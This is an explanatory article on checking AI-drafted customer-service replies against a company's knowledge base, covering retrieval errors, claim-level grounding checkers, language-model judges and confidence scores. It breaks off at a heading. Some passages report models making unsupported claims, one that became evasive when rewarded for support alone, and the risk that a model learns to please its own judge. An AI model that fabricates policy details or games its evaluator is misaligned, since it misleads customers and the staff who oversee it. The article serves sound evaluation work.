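# Verifying AI-suggested answers before customer-service staff use them

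## How AI-suggested answers are made and where they go wrong

Companies that serve customers by chat, email or phone keep their policies, product pages and procedures in a knowledge base, which can run to thousands of documents. Finding the right page while a customer waits takes time, so many service desks give their staff an AI assistant that searches the knowledge base and drafts a reply. Staff then send this suggested answer, edit it or ignore it. Unlike a chatbot, the assistant does not answer customers directly.

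A large language model writes the draft. It is trained on a very large body of text to produce fluent prose, but that text rarely includes a company's internal rules. Without the relevant rule, the model often produces a plausible answer anyway. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from the knowledge base and the model writes an answer from them. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), this reduces fabrication and lets a reader check the answer against the documents behind it. Drafts can still contain fabrications, and incorrect drafts read as smoothly as correct ones.

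### From the customer's question to the reply

Suppose a customer asks an online shop whether she can return headphones that she bought 20 days ago and has opened. Under the shop's policy, customers have 30 days to return unopened goods, but opened audio goods can be returned only if they are faulty. The right reply is therefore no, unless the headphones are faulty. The assistant drafts: "Yes, within 30 days, and return postage is free."

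A reply to a customer's message takes seven steps: the question, the search, the drafting, any automatic checks, the display to staff, the staff member's decision and the sending. The American cable and broadband company Comcast built a tool along these lines for its chat staff, called Ask Me Anything. A paper of the same name (Rome, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it part by part. The tool ran on models from 2023 and early 2024, so its design is a better guide to today's assistants than the paper's figures are.

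At Comcast the staff member types the question, which can introduce errors. For example, someone at the headphones shop might type "return headphones after 20 days" and leave out the word "opened". An assistant that works only from the typed question cannot recover the missing word.

Before any search, the software converts every document to plain text and cuts the text into short pieces, or chunks. A model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the system converts it in the same way and retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are closest. Chunk size affects answer quality. When Comcast's engineers shortened the chunks from 300 words to 100, answer quality fell by 5.7%; when they raised a limit on chunk size from 1,000 characters to 3,000, it rose by 13.2%. GPT-4 scored quality by comparing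 the tool's answers with answers that people had written. The engineers also combined each chunk's embedding with that of its article's title, since a chunk may not mention its topic.

In the version that Comcast tested in early 2024, a second model, a reranker, reordered the 20 closest chunks by relevance. The top three went to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, with the question, some guidelines and an instruction to cite sources. An automatic check withheld drafts that had no citation, most of which said that the model could not find the answer. The check did not test whether the cited article supported the draft, so the headphones draft, including its claim of free postage, would pass with a single citation to the returns policy. Staff saw the answer with references to its source articles and could give it a thumbs up or down before replying to the customer.

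Comcast tried the tool with hundreds of chat staff for a month in late 2023. Conversations took about 10% less time when staff used it than when they used the older search tool, and nearly 80% of ratings were positive. The company then gave it to all its thousands of chat staff, and it came to account for two thirds of typed queries. Rome and colleagues treat the time saved as a reasonable proxy for answer quality, because a bad answer would send staff back to the old search. But a staff member who doesn't recognise a bad answer, such as the headphones draft, and sends it also saves time. The paper reports accuracy only as relative changes, so the share of wrong answers remains unknown. The reranker had a proper A/B test, which ran for three weeks and assigned staff to one version or the other each day. The reranker cut the share of questions without an answer by 11.9% and raised the share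 of positive ratings by 8.9%, both in relative terms, but made no significant difference to handling time or to how often staff escalated a case.

Newer tools draw on more than articles. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at Airbnb that drafts two alternative replies from policies, past cases and live details such as reservation status. Staff, the "agents" of the title, mark which reply they prefer and whether they adopt it. After the company retrained its models on this feedback, the assistant's score for factual accuracy and adherence to policy rose from 0.851 to 0.882.

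Search has also changed. In Comcast's design, the language model only writes from the passages it receives and takes no part in finding them. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* uses the term "agentic" for retrieval in which the model itself decides what to look up. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) applies this to customer support and judges answer quality separately from evidence quality. A model that can search again may recover from a poor first result, but it can also stop at the wrong page.

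### Five errors that could produce the same draft

Several different faults could lie behind the headphones draft, and each needs a different remedy.

| Error | How it happens with the headphones | Does the draft match the material the assistant received? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage | The search finds "Customers may return opened goods within 30 days", a chunk from the kitchenware page that has lost its heading | Yes |
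| Outdated passage | The search finds last year's audio policy, under which opened headphones had 30 days | Yes |
| Unsupported claim | No passage mentions postage, and the draft adds that it is free | No |
| Misread record | The order contains opened headphones and a sealed carrying case, and the model takes the headphones for the sealed item | No |
| Omitted condition | The right passage is there, but the draft leaves out that opened audio goods must be faulty | In part: the 30 days are in the passage, the plain "yes" is not |

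Searches often find the right article but fail to rank it first. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, traced 309 questions through a financial platform's chatbot, which answers customers without staff involvement. The right article was among the first 50 results for 97% of the questions, but it came first for only 42%, or 56% after reranking. A language model that then chose among the top 20 picked the right article 81% of the time. Replacing that model, Qwen3.5-27B, with GPT-4o changed the result by less than one percentage point. Training the reranker on the platform's own questions made a larger difference. On a small set of 37 questions kept aside for testing, it ranked the right article first 76% of the time, up from 57%.

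The most detailed count of errors is in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 832 wrong answers to test questions on finance, law, medicine and similar subjects into 16 types. In 229 cases, the search had missed a relevant passage. In another 207, cutting the documents into chunks had separated a passage from the context that gave it meaning, as with the lost kitchenware heading. The model had misinterpreted a passage in 178 cases. Fabrication, the error that gets most of the public attention, accounted for only 34. These counts are rough because a language model assigned the types, and its labels matched human labels only 40% of the time. They also leave out faults in the documents themselves, such as outdated pages. When the researchers improved the chunking and widened the search,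 wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, but fabrications rose from 34 to 53.

An unsupported claim can closely resemble the source text. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024), in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, give an invented example from a bank. A customer asks about a car loan, and the retrieved article mentions home, car and personal loans but gives 5.5% as a typical mortgage rate. The AI's draft answer then offers car loans from 5.5%. A staff member who glanced at the article would see the same number and might well think the draft was correct.

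Misread records are harder to count because the test questions in Leung and colleagues' count involve no live customer accounts. In the closest example, the model mixed together the cases of two defendants, much as the assistant confuses the headphones with the carrying case. The financial platform's chatbot uses fixed rules to interpret the fields of a customer's record, and the language model receives the result along with the articles. This should help, but Wu and colleagues have not yet measured how well this part works.

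The omitted condition may be the hardest error to notice, because the rest of the answer sounds like the shop's real 30-day rule. Leung and colleagues found just 17 incomplete answers, but they use that label only for answers that are correct in what they do say. In the headphones case, leaving out the condition changes the answer from no to yes, so a reviewer could just as easily classify the error as a misinterpretation.

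### Grounded and correct

A claim is grounded if the passages or records that the assistant received support it, and correct if it is true for this customer under the current rules. A claim can be grounded without being correct, or correct without being grounded, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out. For example, "return postage is free" is correct but ungrounded if the shop does pay for return postage but no retrieved passage mentions it. "Yes, within 30 days" is grounded but incorrect if the search found last year's policy and the rule has since changed.

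For a service desk, the grounded but incorrect answer is the harder of the two to catch, because it agrees with the retrieved passages and a staff member who opens the cited page will find the draft confirmed. Carter (2026), in the trade-press article *Agent Assist Safety*, describes how this happens when a new policy takes effect on Monday but the knowledge base is not updated until Friday, and thousands of conversations in between follow the old rule. Carter gives no data, but the mechanism is plausible.

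An outdated page can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions from medicine, law, software and platform policy whose right answer had changed over time. They took questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then added one outdated document. In a comparison of two small open models, on about 50 questions each, 30% of Llama's right answers and 37% of Qwen's became wrong. When the models were explicitly told to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Up-to-date documents led to the right answer in 97–100% of trials, so the models could use evidence well but were poor at judging whether it still applied. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers in the same kind of test.

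A shop's returns policy is probably a worse case than any of these, because the experiment counts only questions that the model could already answer. A model that wasn't trained on the shop's current rule has no correct answer to compare with the old page.

Dates alone helped little, but a plain statement of when the old rule stopped applying did help. With that statement, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 test cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47, though smaller models gained less. On the shop's old audio page, "valid until 31 March" would therefore help more than "published in January". Someone still has to add that line, and if the knowledge base is four days behind on the policy, the line will be four days late too.

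### Where a check can sit, and what it costs in delay

A check can come before display, at display, before sending or after sending.

A checker can examine the draft before it is displayed, while the staff member waits. Zimmerman and colleagues' checker, which runs at this point, skips sentences with nothing to verify, such as "we can look into that for you", and marks each of the others as supported or unsupported by the retrieved articles. A checker like this should flag the free postage, but it can't catch last year's policy because it compares the draft only with those articles.

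A small specialised model can do this kind of work with almost no noticeable delay. *Protect* (2025) reports a median of 65 milliseconds for a general safety filter to label a piece of text. A large language model acting as a judge is slower. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), the models took roughly 1.5 to 5.9 seconds per item, although they were screening prompts for attacks, not checking answers for accuracy. A human reviewer is far slower still, as in Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice, where a supervisor approves the draft before the adviser sees it.

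The system can also hold back drafts with a low confidence score, a number meant to show how likely an answer is to be correct. The score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers scored at 80% are correct. If only 60 are correct, staff who rely on the score will see twice as many wrong answers as they expect.

Checking a suggestion when it is displayed adds almost no machine time, but it takes some of the staff member's time. Carter recommends a panel beside each suggestion that shows the source text, the name of the policy and the date it was last updated. In the headphones example, a panel headed "Kitchenware" would quickly show the staff member that the suggestion came from the wrong passage. They would need to read the source text more closely to notice the omitted condition.

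Carter would deliberately delay riskier replies before staff send them. Staff could use drafted wording freely, but they would have to confirm recommendations and get approval for anything that commits money or changes a customer's identity details. Confirming takes a few seconds, while the wait for approval depends on how quickly the approver responds. The headphones draft should need approval because it promises a refund and free postage.

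Checking an answer after it is sent doesn't delay the customer's reply and can improve later answers, but it comes too late to help that customer. Airbnb's trial ran on a messaging channel where staff had hours to respond, so they could comment on drafts as they worked. For live chat, Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving most of this feedback until after the reply. In a test on about 2,000 cases, the delay made a negligible difference to most kinds of feedback, except for notes on which documents the assistant had failed to find. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of these notes when staff made them during the conversation and with 63.9% when staff made them afterwards. At the headphones shop, somebody would learn from such a note that the search had never found the audio-goods page.

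## Checking a suggested answer against the company's sources

The usual way to test whether a suggested answer is grounded is to split it into claims and look for evidence for each one in the passages and records the assistant received.

### One claim at a time

Suppose the draft answer about the headphones includes the courtesies that language models tend to add: "Thanks for getting in touch! Yes, within 30 days, and return postage is free. Shall I send you a label?" Suppose too that the search gave the assistant the right policy.

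The checker first splits the draft into claims, which are statements that could each be true or false. The middle sentence contains three, and the thanks and the closing question contain none. The checker then looks for evidence on each claim and attaches a label.

| Part of the draft | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for getting in touch!" | None needed | Set aside |
| The customer can return the opened headphones | The policy allows it only if they are faulty | Partly supported |
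| The time limit is 30 days | The policy gives 30 days | Supported |
| Return postage is free | No passage mentions postage | Not found |
| "Shall I send you a label?" | None needed | Set aside |

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes Walker, a checker at the company T-Tech that uses these labels. Walker also checks whether the context justifies questions. That seems wise, because "Shall I send you a label?" assumes that the customer is allowed to return the headphones.

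The software then has to pass, repair or block the draft. If every claim has support, the draft passes. The free postage claim is easy to repair because the software can delete it and leave the rest of the answer as it is. To repair the "yes", the software has to add the missing condition: "Only if they are faulty. Is anything wrong with them?" If it can't find a wording that the evidence supports, it should block the draft and leave the staff member to search. A repaired draft needs a second check, because rewriting can introduce new errors.

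Deleting unsupported claims can also leave an answer that is fully supported by the sources but not very useful. Stoianov and colleagues had a model rewrite past replies from service staff so that only supported claims remained, then trained another model on the rewritten replies. That model addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of test conversations, compared with 80.4% for a model trained on worked examples from GPT-5.5. The researchers suggest that some of the deleted claims were essential to the answer, but they didn't assess how useful the rewritten replies were, so the cause is uncertain.

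Checkers that use less computation label whole sentences instead of splitting them into claims. The headphones sentence contains one good claim and two bad ones, so a single label would let the staff member know that something is wrong, but not what. Zimmerman and colleagues, whose checker works this way, found that it tended to fail on sentences that were right apart from a minor detail. They thought that having a language model split each sentence first would be less practical for a live service.

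### Recall and false alarms

A checker's recall is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. Both rates are needed to judge a checker, because it could reach perfect recall by flagging everything.

Many papers report precision, the share of flags that are right, instead of the false-alarm rate. Precision depends heavily on how many errors there are to find. If a checker with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reviews 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, it flags 90 unsupported claims and 90 supported ones, so half of its flags are right. If the assistant improves and only 20 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported, the same checker flags 18 unsupported claims and 98 supported ones. About five flags in six are then wrong, and staff would have much less reason to trust them.

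Researchers often fold precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It gives them equal weight, but a service desk may not consider them equally important, because a missed error can reach a customer, while a false alarm wastes a good draft or some of the staff member's attention.

### Small trained classifiers

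In 2024, a small model trained only to check answers against sources was an obvious choice for a busy customer-service desk. Zimmerman and colleagues built one, RAGHalu, from two copies of DeBERTa, a model that labels text rather than generating it. The first copy filters out sentences with nothing to verify, and the second, with 304 million parameters, classifies the rest as supported or unsupported. A single model with three labels had worked less well because it often confused unsupported sentences with those that had nothing to verify.

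The researchers tested RAGHalu on service conversations from a bank, a credit union, a broadband provider and a cryptocurrency software company, all of which already used AI-drafted answers. Three specialists labelled about 50 conversations from each. Just over half of the labelled sentences contained nothing to check, so the first step, separating out the sentences that need checking, matters. On the checkable sentences, the second model averaged an F1 of 0.93 at spotting unsupported ones, compared with 0.83 for GPT-3.5-turbo working from a written prompt. For both steps together, the scores were 0.85 and 0.60.

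GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, so the comparison is little help in choosing a checker now. The variation between companies is more useful, because it shows that a customer-service team could easily choose badly if it relied on another company's results. A Google model for testing factual consistency, used without further training, scored 0.96 on the bank's sentences but 0.73 on the cryptocurrency company's. RoBERTa, another ready-made model, scored 0.97 on the credit union's sentences but 0.55 on the cryptocurrency company's.

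The 0.93 comes from a small test with unusually many errors. The researchers kept a fifth of the sentences for testing, so the test included roughly 95 unsupported sentences across the four companies. In the full set, more than 60% of the checkable sentences were unsupported, and some came from models the researchers had added for variety. If precision and recall were both 0.93, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 11% of the supported sentences. At that rate, about seven in ten of its flags would be false alarms at a desk where only 5% of checkable sentences are unsupported.

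RAGHalu's main strength was its low cost. Zimmerman and colleagues estimated that each check cost at most a fifth as much as with GPT-3.5-turbo, and that a telecoms company with 2 million conversations a month would save more than $105,000 a year. On one public test set, RAGHalu and all the models compared with it made more mistakes as the source text grew longer, which is a reason to send a checker a few well-chosen passages rather than whole manuals.

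### Language models as judges

A general language model can do the same work from written instructions, with no training data. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails*, a worked example for programmers, shows how to do this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The example uses an imaginary support desk whose AI system answers customers directly. GPT-4o reads the policy, the conversation and the reply, then gives each sentence of the reply a 0 or 1 for factual accuracy, relevance, compliance with policy and fit with the conversation. To give a 1 for accuracy, it must quote the line of the policy that supports the sentence. A sentence passes only if it gets a 1 on all four criteria.

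The example reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00, and concludes that the guardrail can accurately identify hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. But neither number measures the share of errors caught, because the code counts accurate replies as positives. The recall of 1.00 means that the guardrail raised almost no false alarms on sentences from accurate replies. The precision of 0.97 means that 97% of the sentences that passed came from accurate replies. A guardrail that passed every sentence would get the same scores if 97% of the sentences came from accurate replies.

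Another problem with the test data is that GPT-4o wrote the policies, the conversations and the accuracy labels. It labelled one reply accurate although the reply promises a customer 10% off and the policy gives no figure, suggesting only a small token of appreciation, such as a discount or voucher. The judge's instructions contain a similar mistake. They give full marks to a reply that grants a refund because the customer ordered a shirt in the last 30 days, although neither the policy nor the conversation gives an order date. A company that copied these instructions would be giving its judge an example that treats an invented order date as acceptable.

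*FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) offers a more careful test, with labels from people. The researchers work at Cresta, which sells AI software to contact centres. Their test set has 410 one-sentence claims about synthetic service conversations, such as why a customer chose a health plan, and the judge decides whether the conversation supports each claim. This is a different task from comparing a draft with a policy, and probably a harder one, because the evidence is often only implied.

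Their instructions split claims very finely. "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" becomes four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. Claims about the reason are easy to overlook in a policy answer. For example, "Yes, within 30 days" implies that the case depends on the date, when it actually depends on the box having been opened.

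Shin and colleagues tried 17 models from 2024 and 2025. When allowed to write out its reasoning, OpenAI's o1 reached an F1 of 0.80 with a plain prompt and 0.86 with the detailed instructions, the best result in the study. The instructions also raised GPT-4o's score from 0.76 to 0.84, but lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 0.83 to 0.73. The researchers had adapted the wording only to o1, so other models might do better with instructions of their own. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest OpenAI model, scored 0.29 when it wrote out its reasoning from the plain prompt, close to the 0.27 that a checker would have scored by flagging every claim, since only 65 of the 410 claims were wrong.

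People struggled with the task as well. Two annotators without guidance reached a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the step-by-step guideline they reached 0.58. Agreement rose to 0.82 after discussion and the removal of ambiguous claims, of which the paper reports 84. The models' scores therefore apply to fairly clear cases. Returns staff also get unclear ones, such as whether headphones count as "opened" if the customer broke the seal but never took them out.

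### Decision models

Several companies now offer decision models as a cheaper kind of judge. A decision model receives some context, a question and a list of allowed answers, then picks one answer and gives a probability for each. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks*, compared nine decision models with 13 ordinary language models. Most of the data came from their employer, Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software.

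Two of the eight tasks come close to checking a suggested answer, though none does exactly that. In one, the model reads a conversation and three knowledge-base articles, then picks the article that answers the customer's question, or picks none. In the other, it rates AI-written summaries and action items, partly on how faithful they are to the source. The table gives results for the pay-per-use models for which Laskar and colleagues list a price per judgement.

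| Model | Type | Picks an acceptable article when there is one | Says "none" when none is relevant | Agreement on faithfulness | Cost of 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | Decision model | 82.0% | 45.0% | 0.66 | $0.10 |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | Decision model | 78.7% | 64.4% | 0.43 | $0.22 |
| GPT-6-Luna-Decisions | Decision model | 76.7% | 60.0% | 0.68 | $0.25 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Language model | 83.0% | 47.8% | 0.74 | $0.32 |
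| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Language model | 77.7% | 73.9% | 0.67 | $2.00 |

Choosing "none" when none fits is called abstention, and the share of such cases that a model gets right is its abstention recall. This ability matters most for a checker. When asked which passage supports the free postage, for example, it should answer "none". JEV was better than Gemini-3.8-Flash at finding a relevant article but much worse at recognising when there wasn't one. Clef, a decision model with 27 billion parameters, chose "none" in only 26% of the cases where it should have. The language model GPT-5.6-Luna had the same problem, with an abstention recall of 28%. Qwen-3.8-27B, a language model that a company can run on its own hardware, had the highest, at 77%.

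Using only answers to which a model gives a high probability reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In a separate task, the models matched customers' requests to a list of intents. JEV was right 97.1% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9, compared with 78.7% overall. It still made 14 errors at that level, and in 12 of them it assigned an intent to a request that matched none on the list. A probability threshold would therefore let through errors of the kind a checker is meant to catch.

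The faithfulness scores measure how closely each model's ratings followed those of GPT-6.1-Sol, a larger language model, with 1 meaning identical ranking. The comparison used no human ratings, so a high score could partly reflect mistakes that both models make. Scores fell steeply as model size decreased, from 0.62 for the version of OpenJev with 27 billion parameters to 0.11 for the version with 9 billion.

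That matters because the smaller versions are faster. On a single A100 graphics processor, the 9-billion-parameter decision models took about 0.4 seconds per request, the 27-billion-parameter versions took 1.2 seconds, and Qwen-3.8-27B took 1.6. A staff member in a live chat could probably tolerate any of these delays. Three separate checks on the headphones draft would cost about 0.6 cents with the most expensive model in the table. This is far less than the staff member's time is worth, so most desks can afford to choose a model by its abstention recall.

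Some assistants, such as Airbnb's, draft two replies, and a company might want a decision model to choose between them. Laskar and colleagues tested this kind of choice by showing pairs of summaries or action items in both orders. In 45.6% of pairs, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions picked whichever was shown first both times.

### Claim checking in a live service: the T-Tech study

Stoianov and colleagues give the fullest account of claim checking in a working service. They describe a system that directly answers customers' questions about a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. The system uses claim checking in building its knowledge base, drafting answers and training its model.

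**Building the knowledge base.** Walker, which runs on GPT-5.2, split 2,760 past replies from service staff into 8,680 factual claims and looked for support in the knowledge base and the customers' records. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question.

Few of the unsupported claims seem to have been mistakes by staff. Manual inspection suggested that staff were wrong in at most about 5% of the examples. About half of the claims concerned customer records that were missing, incomplete or ambiguous. The rest concerned general rules or service procedures that the knowledge base lacked. In one case, a staff member had told a customer that a status would update within 96 hours. Walker couldn't find the rule, so an editor added it.

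The developers had tuned Walker to miss few gaps in the evidence, even if that meant more false alarms. On 100 test examples, it found 90% of the gaps, and 66% of its flags were right. That many mistaken flags are tolerable when an editor has time to review them, but much harder to tolerate when a staff member has a customer waiting. A checker that uses an incomplete knowledge base is likely to flag many true statements.

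The researchers then had GPT-5.5 draft a reply, check it for unsupported claims and broken rules, and revise it. They tested this on 500 conversations that an older, rule-based bot had failed to handle. A separate GPT-5.5 judge flagged answers that made unsupported claims, distorted the evidence or broke a service rule. Self-checking cut the share of flagged answers from 17.5% to 15.8%, but the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need (intent match) also fell, from 86.0% to 82.9%.

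This is a modest gain for the extra work. The remaining 15.8% is more interesting because GPT-5.5 had just checked and approved those answers, then flagged them when used afresh as a judge. A separate check can evidently catch problems that self-checking misses, even with the same model.

**Training on claims.** The largest improvement came from using claim checks to train a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. For each past conversation the model produced eight attempts, a GPT-5.5 judge scored them, and training made the better-scoring kind more likely. The heart of the score was:

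p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p measures how well the evidence the model retrieved supports the claims in its answer, and c measures how much of the human reply the answer covers, counting only the claims that Walker had verified. An answer with perfect support that covers nothing useful scores 0.3, and one that covers everything but has p at 0.5 scores 0.5. An answer needs both full support and full coverage to get full marks. The complete formula also adds a small bonus for consulting the right documents and subtracts marks for broken rules, unanswered needs and overlong output.

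The score needs to reward both support and coverage, as earlier versions showed. When the researchers rewarded support alone, the model became evasive. Intent match was only 61.8%, and the judge flagged 24.8% of its answers. When they rewarded coverage alone, intent match rose to 86.8%, but the judge flagged 76.7% of the answers.

| System | Answers flagged | Intent match | Conversations answered in text |
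|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with self-checking | 15.8% | 82.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B trained on GPT-5.5's examples | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with claim-level training | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

In this table, fewer flagged answers always come with a lower intent match. At least claim-level training did not reduce flagged answers the easy way, by having the model answer fewer questions.

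The errors that remained were mostly distortions of real evidence. The judge found outside facts in only 0.8% of the final model's answers, but distorted evidence in 8.0%. In the paper's made-up example, the source says that a status updates within 96 hours, and the answer says that the bonus arrives within 96 hours. As with the bank's 5.5% car loan, the number is in the source but refers to something else. Better search would barely have helped. On 207 conversations that depended on the knowledge base, giving the model exactly the right passages lowered the share of flagged answers only from 8.3% to 8.2%.

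The researchers compared the judge with human reviewers on 1,025 past answers. About 700 of these had been faulted by at least one reviewer, and the judge flagged 74% of those. Its precision was 0.83, meaning that 83% of the answers it flagged had been faulted by a reviewer. This implies that it also flagged 107 of the 318 answers that nobody had faulted, or about a third.

The researchers read through the disagreements and found that 40 of those 107 flags were correct, because the answers left out required information and the reviewers hadn't noticed the omission. The other 67 flags concerned unsupported but harmless additions. In 70 of the judge's apparent misses, the reviewers had objected to currency symbols that their own software had garbled. The remaining 103 misses were answers with substantive errors that the judge had passed.

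**Results with customers.** In a nine-day trial with 19,118 customers, the model with claim-level training closed 84.4% of conversations without service staff, compared with 85.2% for GPT-5.5. The rates were close even though the model's intent match was much lower, but a closed conversation doesn't always mean the customer's problem was solved.

An eight-day trial then compared the new system with the old bot on about 17,500 conversations each. The new system closed 80.8% of conversations without staff, compared with 63.3% for the old bot, and staff spent 30.4% less time per customer. Fewer customers came back within 48 hours (28.9%, compared with 34.1%). Satisfaction scores were slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance. The new system also had a revised knowledge base and new tools, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from claim checking.

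Expert reviewers found critical errors in five of 722 conversation segments (0.7%). An error counted only if at least three of the five reviewers agreed on its type. Reviewers found at least one error of any severity in 9.3% of interactions during the trial, compared with 25.9% for the old bot. In the first weeks after launch, they found errors in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations, though the mix of questions may have differed.

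With suggested answers, a staff member would see these drafts before the customer did. Staff would probably notice a reply that misses the question more readily than one that gives a wrong deadline. If so, giving up some relevance for better grounding makes more sense for an assistant than for a system that writes to customers on its own.

### Errors that pass the check

A grounding check doesn't test whether the source is current or relevant, so it passes claims drawn from last year's audio policy or the kitchenware page. In *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues list outdated references as an error that the language model does not cause. They recommend versioning the documents in the document store, setting periods of validity and testing whether the documents are still current. They also recommend blocking claims that have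 no source, but this doesn't stop outdated claims, because those do have a source.

A checker that can't see the customer's order flags a correct delivery date as unsupported, as Walker did with many true statements by staff. If its instructions are lax, it accepts an invented date instead, as in OpenAI's shirt example. T-Tech's judge could use the conversation to understand the request but not as evidence. That rule is sensible for an order date but awkward for the headphones, because perhaps only the customer knows whether they are faulty, and the draft should then ask.

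Omitted conditions are hard to catch because the checker looks for evidence for what the draft says, and a missing condition isn't in the draft. The checker gave the bare "yes" the label "partly supported" only because it compared the answer with the whole rule. A less strict checker could match "within 30 days" to the policy's 30 days and pass the sentence. T-Tech addressed this by listing what an answer must include. Its reviewers went through 674 answers, and the researchers turned the recurring faults into 14 yes-or-no checks and kept ten for training. One fault the reviewers noted was leaving out when a bonus would arrive. The headphones shop could likewise require every reply about opened audio goods to mention the fault condition, though such a list covers only omissions that somebody has already noticed.

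An answer can also include true information that it shouldn't. T-Tech's records show the inviter's bonus even when the customer asking is the invited friend, who isn't supposed to be told the amount. A claim-by-claim check would find the amount in the record and approve the claim, so the researchers also gave their judge the disclosure rules.

Errors shared by the drafting model and its judge are the hardest to count. If both interpret "opened audio goods" as excluding headphones, the judge will approve the draft, and nothing in the log will look wrong. T-Tech ran this risk because GPT-5.5 supplied the score both in training and on the benchmark, so the model could have learned to produce answers that GPT-5.5 in particular scores highly.

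The researchers therefore had three other models rescore the answers. All three gave better scores to answers after claim-level training than after training on GPT-5.5's examples, but they disagreed widely on how many answers were bad, so the size of the improvement remains uncertain. Kimi K3 flagged 1.5% of the final model's answers, while GPT-5.5 had flagged 8.6%. Human assessors who didn't know which system had written each answer gave stronger evidence that claim-level training was better. On 800 live conversations for each model, they found unsupported claims in 5.0% of answers after training on GPT-5.5's examples and in 0.6% after claim-level training.

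A desk with no budget for 800 reviews can still have someone with access to the full customer records read a small random sample of the drafts its checker passed. If the model and the checker share a misreading, the resulting errors will be among the passed drafts.

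## The confidence signals a language model can give

Besides using a checker to compare drafts with the company's sources, an operator can look for doubtful drafts by measuring the model's confidence when it wrote them. Common methods differ widely in how much they cost to run and how much access to the model they need, and none directly measures whether a draft is true.

### Token probabilities

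A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks a token, usually with some randomness. The model already computes the chosen tokens' probabilities as it writes the draft, so they need almost no extra computation, but the company needs a model or provider that returns them.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but the result shrinks as the text gets longer. A 100-token answer in which every token had a probability of 95% has a total probability of only 0.6%, although no single step was in much doubt. The usual remedy is to average over the length. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use this formula:

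score = exp( (1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, x) )

Here n is the number of tokens, tᵢ is the token at position i, and x is everything the model received, including the instructions, question and retrieved passages. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the 100-token answer scores 0.95.

Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the word that decides the answer. Suppose the headphones draft "Yes, within 30 days" has five tokens, with a probability of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.95 for each of the other four. The draft scores 0.87, even though other first words had a combined probability of 0.4. If the draft opens with ten tokens of thanks at 0.99 each, the score rises to 0.95, so a wrong answer can look safer just because it is polite. Scoring only the words that decide the answer would help, if the software can identify them.

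The score also depends on the wording, because it measures how likely the model was to write these exact words after this prompt. "Yes, within 30 days" and "You have 30 days to return them" mean much the same to the customer, but they split the probability between them, so each scores lower than it would without the other. A common phrase can score highly whatever this shop's policy is. For example, many shops pay for return postage, so the model may be very likely to write "return postage is free" even if this shop charges for it.

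### Confidence stated in words or as a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its draft is to be correct, from 0 to 100%. The model can give this number at the end of the draft or in reply to a second request that includes the draft. The software then reads the number from the reply. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens or one short extra request.

The confidence number a model writes is generated text, just like the draft answer. Nothing in the method ensures that answers marked "70%" are right 70% of the time. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked a version of the open model Qwen3-8B for its confidence on factual questions. Its stated confidence averaged 91%, but 31% of its answers were right.

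Models also express confidence in phrases such as "I believe" and "probably". Readers interpret these phrases differently, so Yeh and colleagues represent each one by a range of probabilities instead of one number. Their software can also take a confidence score, look up phrases that convey about that much confidence, and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. However, language models produced the ratings behind the phrase list, so the list may not match how service staff understand "probably".

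Hedged wording in a suggested answer can also reach the customer, because a staff member may send the draft unchanged. "You can probably return them" is little use to a customer deciding whether to go to the post office. Showing the model's confidence as a number beside the draft keeps the hedge out of the reply.

### Agreement among repeated samples

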